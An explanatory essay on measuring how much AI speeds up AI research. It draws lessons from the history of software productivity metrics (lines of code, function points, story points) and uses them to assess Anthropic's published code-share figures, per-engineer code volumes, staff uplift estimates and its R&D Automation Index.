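# What software productivity measurement teaches about measuring AI speedups of AI research

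## What is being measured when a company says AI speeds up its research?

Software productivity is the amount of useful software people produce for the effort they spend. Companies, armed forces and academics have tried to measure it since the 1960s, using counts of code and features, delivery times, surveys and experiments. Since about 2025, the developers of the most capable AI systems have published similar figures about their own work as evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research and development (AI R&D). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) defines AI R&D as scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. This includes data collection, new algorithms and chip design as well as programming. But programming leaves the most records that can be counted, so figures about code are usually the easiest to produce.

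### Output and its stand-ins

Productivity is output divided by the input used to make it. For software, the input is fairly easy to measure in hours or salaries, so disputes are nearly always about what counts as output. A factory that makes identical bolts can count them, but nobody needs the same program written twice, so software has no natural unit of output. People instead use a proxy, something easy to count that stands in for what they want to know.

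Suppose two programmers spend a week building a login page for an online shop. Their activity is what they do during the week, such as typing, testing and sitting in meetings. Their output is what they produce, which someone could count as one page or as 600 lines of code. The outcome is what changes as a result, such as customers getting into their accounts and fewer of them calling the help desk about forgotten passwords.

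Suppose another pair builds an equivalent page in the same week with 200 lines, because they found an existing component that does most of what the page needs. How the two pairs compare depends on how output is defined. The first pair is three times as productive if output is measured in lines, but the pairs are equal if it is measured in pages. If they are judged by outcome, the second pair may well be ahead, since the shop has less code to maintain.

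Outcomes reflect value better than activity does, but they are hard to trace to a person's work because they have many causes. Calls to the help desk, for example, may have fallen because the shop had fewer customers that month. Activity is easy to count and to trace to a person, but it is a poor measure of value. Most of the history of software productivity measurement is a search for an acceptable compromise between the two.

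### A faster task, a more productive team, faster progress

"AI speeds up our research" can mean at least three things, and announcements often run them together.

Task speedup is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Toner and colleagues report that a machine learning researcher said AI models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours, on well-chosen tasks. That qualifier matters because a speedup applies to the task on which it was measured, and people tend to give AI the tasks it does well.

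Uplift is how much more a person or team produces with AI than they would without it. It can be far smaller than the task speedup. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its AI model Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and that the engineer in charge estimated a human would have needed four years to do the same. That is an enormous task speedup, but a manager would probably not have given an engineer four years for this work, and Anthropic lists the fixes among work that would not have happened otherwise. The company gained the value of having those errors fixed, which could be far less than the value of four years of engineering on things it would have chosen to do.

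Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is one of Anthropic's models) distinguishes four meanings of "uplift". A company could ask how much faster its whole staff would have to work at everything, including meetings and thinking, to make up for losing AI, or how many more staff it would need instead. It could also ask how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, or what fraction of the work AI did. The answers can differ widely. Quadrupling the staff is worth much less than having the same people work four times as fast, because people have to coordinate. And the time last week's work would have taken without AI includes time for tasks that staff took on only because AI made them quick.

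A progress multiplier is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they would without AI's help in the research. This is the quantity that matters for forecasts about AI, and it is the furthest removed from anything a company can count directly.

A small example shows how far the three can diverge. A researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them writing code. An AI tool makes the coding five times faster, so it now takes 2 hours. The task speedup is 5. The old week's work fits into 32 hours, and if the researcher fills the 8 spare hours with more of the same mix of work, weekly output rises by a factor of 40/32, or 1.25. Suppose further that half of the company's progress in AI capability comes from its researchers' work and half from training on ever more chips, which the tool does not affect. The pace of progress is then

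½ × 1.25 + ½ × 1 = 1.125

times what it was. So one tool, in one week, yields a task speedup of 5, an uplift of 1.25 and a progress multiplier of about 1.13. The shares are invented, and an honest press release could lead with any of the three numbers.

The gap persists in more serious models. Redwood Research estimates that if staff did everything four times faster, AI R&D would speed up by only about 2.15 times, since their experiments would still compete for the same computing power. It estimates that AI progress as a whole would speed up by about 1.75 times, since roughly a third of that progress comes from larger training runs. Using other constants that Redwood Research finds somewhat plausible would change the result a good deal.

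The same reasoning also works in reverse. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own labour by much more, perhaps tenfold, though she calls that figure very uncertain. On either model, doubling the pace of progress is a more dramatic claim than producing eight times as much code, even though the multiplier is smaller.

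### The figures AI developers publish

Five kinds of figure now circulate. Anthropic has supplied an example of each:

- The share of code written by AI: more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged (accepted into its shared codebase) as of May 2026.
- Code per engineer: in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024.
- Staff estimates: the median answer among 130 research employees in March 2026 was that AI let them produce about four times as much.
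- Automation indices: Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work, as Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported for the news site Engadget.
- Capability trends: the length of task that AI models can reliably complete on their own has been doubling roughly every four months.

Only the staff estimates are directly about uplift, and they rest on what people believe about their own work. The share of code written by AI doesn't measure speed, because AI could write 80% of a company's code without speeding up the work if engineers spent as long checking it as they used to spend typing. An automation index has the same limit, since it measures how work is divided between people and AI, not how much faster the work gets done.

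Capability trends are the closest of these measures to an outcome, but like most outcomes, they can have many causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of capability in April and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, drove the acceleration. They are an advance in how developers build AI, and they would have made capabilities improve faster whether humans or AI had written the code behind them.

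Turning a trend into a progress multiplier requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI's help. The closest public attempt is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The pace estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other developers.

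Even a firm figure of 2 here would not mean a progress multiplier of 2. Some of the acceleration has causes other than AI, which lowers the multiplier. But the baseline is the preceding twelve months, when AI was already giving some help, which raises it. It isn't obvious which correction is larger.

### Who wants the figures, and what they can get

Managers want measurements of AI speedup so they can decide which tasks to give to AI and whether to spend the next million dollars on engineers or computing power. A rough proxy may be good enough for them, because they can see the work it stands for and will notice when the number stops reflecting that work.

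Outsiders have no such check, and they are asking the larger question of whether AI is starting to build its own successors. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, each generation of systems speeds up the development of the next. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, notes that more than 1,300 people working at leading AI developers made a joint appeal in July 2026. They asked Washington to work with other countries on ways to "pace" the automation of AI R&D. Pacing that work would require a way to measure its speed.

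Companies have also tied commitments to the answer. According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at capability progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that the automation of research is a plausible cause. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that it had not reached a doubling, though SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the company has now passed the doubling threshold. An estimate that spans 1.1 to 2.9 is compatible with all of these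 views, because the threshold is 2.

Outsiders had even less evidence to work with. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society, and Toner and colleagues published its findings in January 2026. They judged the existing evidence, including benchmarks, insufficient for measuring, understanding or forecasting the automation of AI R&D. They also found that outsiders depended almost entirely on the patchy information companies chose to release. Companies often have little incentive to spend resources on collecting such information, what they do collect may be commercially sensitive, and they may share it selectively, for instance to support a story that attracts investment. New transparency rules in the European Union and California did little to help because they did not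 focus on indicators of this kind.

A more awkward finding was that better data might not settle the argument, because participants who expected explosive progress and those who expected a plateau could each fit contrary evidence into their view. If a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expect a plateau see a limit on general intelligence, while those who expect explosive progress see clumsy software that will soon be fixed. Toner and colleagues still favoured collecting the indicators because even a partial picture would be better than the present one.

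METR's assessment improves on that position. Over eleven weeks its team reviewed internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore have to take much of the support for METR's conclusions on trust.

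### Measures under pressure

Using a number to make decisions changes how people behave. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording in 1997: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on the evaluation of social programmes, similarly argued in 1976 that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was school tests, whose scores are a fair guide to learning under ordinary teaching but a poor one when teachers teach to the test.

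Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes unreliable once it is used as a target, and Campbell's law is that the work being measured also gets worse. If the online shop paid its programmers by the line of code, the line count would stop measuring anything useful, and the login page would have more code than it needs.

Anthropic says it does not reward staff for lines of code. If so, they have little incentive to write extra code just to raise the count. But companies also face outside pressures on the speedup figures they report. A high figure may please investors, while a low one may postpone obligations, since several developers' safety frameworks call for stricter measures when AI R&D is automated. There is no public evidence that anyone has distorted a figure in either direction, but outsiders would find it hard to check.

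Lines of code were the first software measure, used in the 1960s, when each line was often a separate punched card and large customers wanted to forecast what big systems would cost. In 1979 Allan Albrecht of IBM proposed function points, which score a program by what it does for its users. From the mid-2010s a research programme called DORA popularised measures of how quickly and reliably teams deliver changes. In 2021 researchers at GitHub, Microsoft and the University of Victoria proposed SPACE, a framework that uses activity counts alongside surveys and other evidence. In 2023 the consultancy McKinsey angered many engineers with a scheme for measuring developers. Randomised trials of AI coding assistants, in which chance decides who (or which task) gets the tool, began to appear the same year. By 2026 AI developers were publishing automation indices, staff estimates of uplift and counts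 of merged lines of code.

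## Why did counting lines of code fail, and does the failure return with AI-written code?

A count of lines of code depends on which lines people agree to count, and that choice can make the result many times larger or smaller. The measure looks objective because, once they have agreed, a computer can count the lines in seconds, and two people who run the same counting program on the same files will get the same answer.

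Physical lines are the lines of text in a file, usually excluding blank lines and comments (notes for human readers, which the computer ignores). A logical line is one complete instruction, however many physical lines it takes up. For instance, the online shop's login page needs an instruction to show an error message when the password is wrong. One programmer might type it on a single line, while another might spread it over four and put the brackets on lines of their own. The logical count is the same for both, but the second programmer's physical count is four times as high.

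Changes to existing code are harder to count. Suppose that in one week an engineer writes a new feature in 400 lines and replaces 500 old lines with 200 better ones. She also writes 1,000 lines of scripts that she runs once and never merges, and she merges a 3,000-line settings file that a tool generated for her. Her output for the week could be any of these:

| What the company counts | Lines |
|---|---|
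| Merged lines added, including the generated file | 3,600 |
| Everything she wrote herself, including the scripts | 1,600 |
| Merged lines added that she wrote herself | 600 |
| The same, minus the lines she deleted | 100 |

All four counts are reasonable, but a company that switched from the last to the first would see her measured output rise 36-fold without her doing anything differently.

### What line counts are good for

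Line counts work best as a measure of size. In 1981 Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American aerospace company TRW, published COCOMO (the Constructive Cost Model), which forecasts how much work a program will take from how long it is likely to be. Boehm fitted the model to 63 past projects. For a small team working on a familiar kind of program, the basic version is

effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

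so a program of 10,000 lines should take about 27 person-months. The exponent is slightly above 1 because work grows a little faster than size, as larger programs need more coordination. Software that has to run under tight constraints, such as a flight control system, has a multiplier of 3.6 and an exponent of 1.20, which gives 57 person-months for the same 10,000 lines.

Boehm reported that the basic version of his model forecast effort to within a factor of two only about 60% of the time. The fuller versions also adjust for things like staff experience. Even a rough forecast is useful to someone who has to bid for a contract, and it depends on the assumption that longer programs of the same kind take more work, not that they are better.

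Lines of code can help estimate what a job will cost, but dividing them by effort to measure productivity treats them as if they were what the customer is paying for.

### How better tools came to look worse

Capers Jones, who studied programming at IBM in the 1970s, showed that counting lines can make an improvement in productivity look like a decline. Early programmers worked in assembler, in which a line is roughly one instruction to the processor. Higher-level languages let them express the same thing in fewer lines. A program might need 10,000 lines and 15 person-months in assembler, but only 3,000 lines and 8 person-months in a higher-level language. The same program then takes little more than half the work, yet lines per person-month fall from about 667 to 375. If a person-month costs $10,000, the program's cost falls from $150,000 to $80,000, while the cost per line rises from $15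 to about $27.

This happens because much of the work does not depend on the language. Suppose finding out what the customer wants, designing the program and documenting it take 5 person-months in either language. The assembler team then spends 10 person-months writing 10,000 lines, and the team using the higher-level language spends 3 writing 3,000. Both write 1,000 lines a month while coding. The higher-level language scores worse only because the 5 fixed months are spread over fewer lines, and a language that needed even fewer lines would score worse still. A company that chose its tools by this measure would have stayed with assembler. Jones eventually called the use of line counts for economic comparisons professional malpractice.

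The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra objected more generally. In 1988 he argued that people should think of lines of code as "lines spent", not "lines produced", and that the usual practice entered them on the wrong side of the ledger. Somebody has to read, test and maintain every line for as long as the program is in use. On this view, the pair who built the login page in 200 lines instead of 600 got the same result and left a third as much code to maintain.

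The best-known example comes from Apple, where in early 1982 the managers of the Lisa computer project began asking engineers to report on a form how many lines of code they had written each week. According to Andy Hertzfeld, another Apple programmer, Bill Atkinson had just reworked a central part of the Lisa's graphics software, which he had written, making it almost six times as fast and about 2,000 lines shorter. Atkinson entered -2000 on the form, and after a few more weeks the managers stopped asking him to fill it in. The measure had counted his improvement as negative output. Counting only the lines added would have hidden this problem, since a rewrite adds lines as well as removing them. Most measures of AI-written code count lines added or merged.

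### Anthropic's counts

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Whether this came true at Anthropic depends on which code is counted. About seven months later, Amodei said that it was "absolutely true" within the company, then added that it held on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded, partly from private conversations with employees, that AI wrote more like 50% of merged code. The share was probably closer to 90% when counting all code that was at all useful, such as scripts that run once.

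Anthropic defined its later figures more clearly. It reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged to production in May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company launched its programming tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its tracing system misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not traced to Claude include files that other software generated. The company's leaders have also estimated a share of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

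Anthropic's article gives two different baselines for the eightfold rise in merged lines per engineer: 2024 in one place and 2021 to 2025 in another. The 2024 baseline makes more sense, because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, puts merged lines per engineer at 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

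Dividing by the number of engineers also raises the question of who counts as an engineer. Anthropic divides by "active contributors", meaning anyone who has contributed code in the past twelve months. If sales staff start writing small programs with Claude, they enter the count and will probably lower the average, which rises again if occasional contributors stop. Kwa doubts that this has happened enough to matter.

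Anthropic attributes the eightfold rise to "the typical engineer", but according to Kwa the figure is total code divided by total contributors, so a few very heavy users can pull it up. Gergely Orosz reported in *The Pulse* that the median user of Cursor, another AI coding tool, generates about 700 lines a week with it, while a user at the 90th percentile generates close to 9,000. If nine people on a team generate 700 lines each and a tenth generates 9,000, the mean is 1,530, more than twice what nine of the ten produce. The result therefore depends on how a company treats outliers, for instance on whether it caps the number of lines one person can contribute to the average.

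Anthropic published higher figures in the autumn. On 26 October it submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public. The next day, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026) reported that Claude now wrote 90% of the code. An amended filing a week later stated that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September and that the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026).

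| Period | Share of code that AI wrote | Code per engineer (2024 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 50% of merged code (Redwood Research's estimate) | 2.5 |
| First quarter of 2026 | not stated | 5.8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | more than 80% of merged code (May) | 8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | more than 90% of contributions (September) | more than 45 |

Code per engineer rose by about 40% between the first and second quarters and then, oddly, more than fivefold in the next three months. It is unclear whether Anthropic counted the two figures the same way. "Code contributed" could include material that "lines merged" leaves out, and the example of the engineer's week shows how much that can matter.

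The shares and volumes together give another reason for caution. If engineers merged eight times as much code in the second quarter as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% was 1.6 times an engineer's total output in 2024. On the autumn figures, the remaining 10% could be as much as 4.5 times that output. People are unlikely to be typing more code than they did before they had AI, especially as one Anthropic employee reported not having written any for about five months. More likely, much of the remainder is code that Claude wrote but the tracing system missed, or files that other software generated. That supports Anthropic's claim that its share figures are conservative. It also suggests that the volume figures include much text that nobody would have counted as an engineer's work in 2024.

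### How 90% of the code can mean less than twice the output

Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that even if AI really wrote 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive. A naive reading would put the gain at tenfold, since people would write only one line in ten. Redwood's main reason was that AI makes very low-value code easy to produce, so people generate a lot of it, which raises the AI share but adds little to what they achieve. Staff at an AI company may also use AI more than is efficient, to learn how to get the most from it or to test their own product.

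Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day. With AI, the total rises to 1,000, and AI writes 900 of them. If 100 of the lines do the job the engineer would have done anyway, and each of the other 900 is worth a tenth as much, the day's code is worth as much as 190 of the old lines. The line count has risen tenfold and AI has written 90% of the code, but the value has not quite doubled.

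A commenter on Redwood Research's post found it hard to believe that the gain was so small. Good organisations review code before merging it, the commenter argued, so the quality of merged code would have to have fallen a long way. The commenter would have been surprised by a gain of less than fourfold.

This objection confuses the quality of code with its value. Reviewers mainly check whether code works and whether colleagues can understand it, and code can pass both tests without being worth much. Kwa gives examples from METR, where people now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, or a complete rework of a project's statistics for a single check. All of that could be good code. The objection is still partly right, because reviewing takes time and a team short of reviewers has a reason to turn away code it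 doesn't need. Human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. But Claude now also reads every proposed change before it can merge, so checking code has become easier, as writing it has.

Anthropic's figures from early 2026 fit Redwood Research's guess better than the reader's. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* reported that its teams were writing 70–90% of their code with help from Claude Code. It also reported that merged pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues review) per engineer per day had risen by 67% as use of the tool spread. Writing code with help from AI is a looser standard than AI writing the code, and pull requests vary in size. But a 67% rise is far less than a fourfold one. It is also much smaller than the rise in lines per engineer at about that time, which may mean that the typical pull request had become longer.

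With eight times as many lines of code, the gain would stay under twofold only if each extra line were worth less than a seventh of an old one. That seems possible if most of the extra code is for tasks such as dashboards and one-off checks. With 45 times as many lines, the limit is one forty-fourth. Kwa argues that the value can't be close to zero. Kwa and most colleagues at METR get less than a 25-fold speedup on these marginal tasks, so if they still choose to do them when they could be writing essential code by hand, the results should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much. At that minimum, eight times the code would be worth about 1.3 times as much as before, so the argument does not rule out Redwood Research's guess.

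### From eight times the code to an estimate of uplift

Kwa's own estimate is higher. He starts from a standard formula in economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else the researcher does:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If AI multiplies the amount of code by 8 and leaves the other work unchanged, research output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.83. Additional code helps less and less when the amount of thinking, writing and talking to colleagues stays the same.

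The formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work, and nobody knows the true degree. Kwa found that this hardly changes the estimated uplift for an eightfold rise in code. If code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less of their time coding. They could then have produced eight times the code only if AI had made coding more than 20 times faster, which would free a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will spend most of their time coding, and a speedup of about 5 would explain the rise. The estimated uplift is 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second. It falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI is assumed to speed up unimportant code more than important code. Kwa settles on about 2.5, counting only the help that AI gives with code.

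All of this assumes that a line written in 2026 is equivalent to a line written in 2024, which Kwa acknowledges is doubtful. The only direct evidence he cites on length comes from METR's randomised trial in early 2025. Among the ten developers who had tasks both with and without AI allowed, changes contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines when AI was allowed. Adjusting for the central value of 1.83, which Kwa calls sketchy, reduces the eightfold rise to about 4.4 and the uplift to roughly 2. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thinks Kwa reads too much into one metric. He points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is nearer 2.5 than 8. Kwa's basic formula would convert that into an uplift of about 1.6.

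So the same count of merged lines could reflect an uplift of 1.6 or 2.8, depending on two corrections that nobody outside Anthropic can make. In March, the median employee estimated an uplift of about 4, though that covered all kinds of work, not only code.

### The bias now runs the other way

Counting lines fails for AI-written code, as it did for higher-level languages, because the value of a line changes when the tool changes. A higher-level language does more with each line, so the count understates the gain. With AI the error runs the other way, because lines become easier to produce and people write more of them than the job needs, so the count overstates the gain.

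Suppose a team uses AI to write the program from Jones's paradox in the higher-level language, and the AI produces 6,000 lines where people would have written 3,000. Prompting and checking take 1 person-month, compared with 3 for coding by hand, and the fixed work still takes 5.

| How the team writes the program | Lines | Person-months | Lines per person-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembler | 10,000 | 15 | 667 |
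| Higher-level language | 3,000 | 8 | 375 |
| Higher-level language with AI (invented figures) | 6,000 | 6 | 1,000 |

Moving from assembler to the higher-level language made the team almost 1.9 times as productive, but its productivity measured in lines of code fell by 44%. Adding AI makes the team 1.33 times as productive, while the same measure rises by 167%. The fixed work adds to the distortion in both cases because it is spread over fewer lines in a short program than in a long one.

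In Jones's day, a manager who saw lines per month hold steady after a change of programming language could be confident that the real gain was positive. Anthropic's eightfold figure, by contrast, is better read as a rough ceiling on the real gain, and the company similarly calls it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The headline of TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) wrongly presents the later figure, a 45-fold increase in code, as an increase in productivity.

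The ceiling is only rough, because some valuable work adds few lines or removes them. Anthropic says its staff use Claude to clean up old code, which they had put off doing for years. A line count gives little credit for this work, just as it gave Atkinson none. It also matters whether AI-written code is as good as human code and what it costs to maintain.

### How much the trend still shows

The Lisa managers' form gave engineers a reason to produce more of whatever it counted. Anthropic's policy of not rewarding staff for lines of code addresses that problem, but not Redwood Research's argument, which doesn't depend on any incentive to raise the count. People will build a dashboard of marginal value simply because it now takes ten minutes. Kwa adds that coding with AI can be fun, which may lead researchers to write code that does little for their research.

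A better defence of counting lines is that the trend is informative even if the level is not. Redwood Research accepts a version of this, and thinks merged lines may be worth tracking because they are easier to measure than the overall speedup. Anthropic's curve supports the idea. After four flat years, it turned upwards when Claude began to run code, and again when Claude began to work for longer without supervision. Some real change in how people worked must have caused this. Kwa also argues that wordiness explains little of the rise from 2.5 to 8, because AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period and the later models were not much wordier than the earlier ones.

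But a trend in lines tracks a trend in output only while the value of an average line stays roughly constant. Wordiness may well have levelled off, but there is no similar reason to expect the share of code that is barely worth writing to level off, since each improvement in the tools means code takes less effort to write, and so more low-value work becomes worth doing.

The third-quarter figure of 45 is a hard test for the trend. Putting it into Kwa's basic formula gives an uplift of 6.7. The estimate also becomes sensitive to the degree of substitution, which happened to matter little only for increases of around 7 or 8 times. With an increase of 45 times, the two cases that gave 2.75 and 2.91 give about 3.7 and 12. Kwa estimates that an uplift of about 3.5 would double the overall pace of a company's AI R&D, so on any of these values Anthropic would already have passed the doubling in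 its safety policy.

According to Europa Press, however, the amended filing said only that Anthropic could reach that threshold imminently, and based this on expectations about future models, not current ones. The company may be wrong about this, as Cotra believes. But METR's October estimate was only a rough doubling of pace, and no other published measure of Anthropic's work rose fivefold in a quarter. More likely, most of the lines added since the spring are worth very little, or Anthropic counted them differently.

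## Can a standard unit of work replace lines of code?

Lines of code are a misleading measure because the amount of text in a program depends on the tool that produced it. Users care about what a program does, so one remedy is to count that instead. Allan Albrecht, who wanted to compare projects at IBM that used different programming languages, presented such a measure in 1979, called the function point.

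### How function points work

A person reads the program's specification, counts five types of elements, and assigns points to each element. Albrecht's first version had four types, and he added external files a few years later. The table shows the count for an imaginary online shop, using the average weight for each type.

| Element | Example | Number | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: data that come in and change the records | a customer places an order | 10 | 4 | 40 |
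| Outputs: information the program works out and presents | the monthly sales report | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Inquiries: requests to look up stored data | a customer checks a delivery address | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Internal files: data the program maintains | the customer accounts | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| External files: data another program maintains | the courier's price list | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| Total | | | | 154 |

In a real count the weights vary, so that a simple input earns 3 points, an average one 4 and a complex one 6. The sum is called the unadjusted total. The counter then rates 14 characteristics of the whole system, such as how fast it must respond and how easy it must be to install, from 0 (no influence) to 5 (strong influence), and multiplies the total by

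0.65 + 0.01 × (sum of the 14 ratings)

If the ratings sum to 35, the factor is 1 and the shop stays at 154 points. If they sum to 45, the factor is 1.10 and the shop has about 169. The lowest and highest possible ratings would give about 100 and 208, so the adjustment alone can double the score for the same list of functions.

Function points resolve Jones's paradox. Suppose that his example program comes to 100 points. The assembler team needed 15 person-months, so it produced 6.7 points per person-month. The team with the higher-level language needed 8 and produced 12.5. The measure rises by a factor of almost 1.9, as productivity did. In the invented version where AI cut the work to 6 person-months, the measure rises by another third, which is also right, even though the AI wrote twice as many lines as people would have. The best defence of function points is that, whatever their flaws,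 they don't depend on the language or on how wordy the programmer is.

Function points don't adjust for the value of the work, however. A sales report that nobody opens counts for as many points as one the whole company relies on. If staff build more reports because AI makes them easy to build, function points per engineer will go up, much as lines of code per engineer did.

### Can two people get the same count?

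Counting function points requires judgement, for instance about whether two similar screens are one inquiry or two. In 1990 the Australian researchers Graham Low and Ross Jeffery tested how much this affects the counts. They gave the same program specifications to 22 professionals from seven organisations, who all counted function points in their jobs, and to 20 inexperienced people they had trained. Counts by experienced people in the same organisation were mostly within about 30% of the average. Each organisation also had its own variant of Albrecht's rules, so comparisons between organisations were even less reliable.

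Chris Kemerer's 1993 field experiment was more reassuring. It collected more than 100 counts of 27 real business systems. Two people counting the same system by the standard rules differed by about 12% on average, and the results of two different counting methods were closely correlated (0.95). With an error of 12%, one can detect a doubling of productivity but not a 5% improvement since last year.

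Counting function points is also much slower than counting lines of code, which a computer can do in seconds. Capers Jones, who preferred function points to lines, estimated that a trained counter covers roughly 400 to 600 points a day, at a cost of about $6 a point. Counting the shop's points would cost under $1,000, but counting a system of 10,000 points would cost about $60,000 and take one person a month.

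### Where the weights come from

Albrecht settled the weights, such as 10 points for an internal file and 4 for an input, by "debate and trial" at IBM, and they reflected the business systems that his colleagues were building. Charles Symons, a British consultant, objected in 1988 that the steps between simple and complex were also far too coarse. An element with over a hundred pieces of data could earn at most about twice as many points as an element with one.

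A more serious omission is algorithmic difficulty. A program that takes in addresses and plans the shortest route for the shop's delivery vans would earn about as many points as a form that stores an address and prints a label. Jones tried to fix this in 1986 by adding algorithms as a sixth element, but someone then had to decide how many points an algorithm was worth.

This omission makes the measure nearly useless for AI research. A new training method that produces the same model with half the computing power adds no inputs, outputs or files, so it scores zero. Atkinson's rewrite of the Lisa graphics would also score zero, which understates the work, though less than the -2000 lines of code he reported.

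Many software teams have given up on a universal unit and use story points, which are much quicker to assign. A team picks a familiar job, calls it 3 points, and estimates every other job relative to it. The team's velocity is the number of points it finishes in a fortnight, which helps it decide how much to take on next. But points aren't comparable between teams. If a manager starts ranking teams by velocity, a team can rise in the ranking by calling the login page 5 points instead of 3, which gives it 67% more points for the same work. This can happen without cheating, because a generous estimate feels prudent when someone is watching the total. Ron Jeffries, who helped develop the method that story points came from, wrote in 2019 that he may have invented them and that, if so, he was sorry.

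### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic took a different approach in September 2026 with its R&D Automation Index, which appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index grades how much of each task on a fixed list of research tasks AI does, and it has no unit of output. Like function points, it still needs a set of categories, a scale, and someone to apply the scale consistently.

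The scale comes from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations by their tasks, and economists use it to study automation. Its descriptions are too broad for AI research. The first task it lists for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could be almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks, in six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It rated each task on how much current AI automates it:

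| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing useful | everything |
| 1, marginal | occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | the work, in the same way as before |
| 2, assists | speeds up or improves parts of the task | drive most of it and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | large chunks, under close direction | make the decisions and join the pieces |
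| 4, leads | most of the task, from a high-level request | supervise, correct and approve |
| 5, autonomous | the whole task | little or nothing |

Epoch AI called these ratings "quite subjective" and invited others to find better ways of making them. Anthropic kept the scale, with the levels named AL0 to AL5, but built a much longer list from its own records.

Anthropic began by sampling weeks of staff members' work. The material came from work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July 2026, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. This produced about 15,000 tasks, which Anthropic sorted into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. It then froze the list so that later results would refer to the same work. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed,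 and a separate Claude model acting as judge assigned the levels of AI contribution.

The result for August 2026 was that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, meaning that 26% was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. None was at AL5. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so about two thirds was at AL3, where people still direct the work closely.

At AL4 a person still sets the task, corrects the work and approves the result, so the 26% does not mean that Claude does a quarter of the research by itself. It also does not mean that AI saves a quarter of the staff's time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) adds that the index does not test how good AI is at research compared with people. The figure rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, but the rate of progress could have changed much less over that time. METR put that rate at roughly double what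 it was a year earlier.

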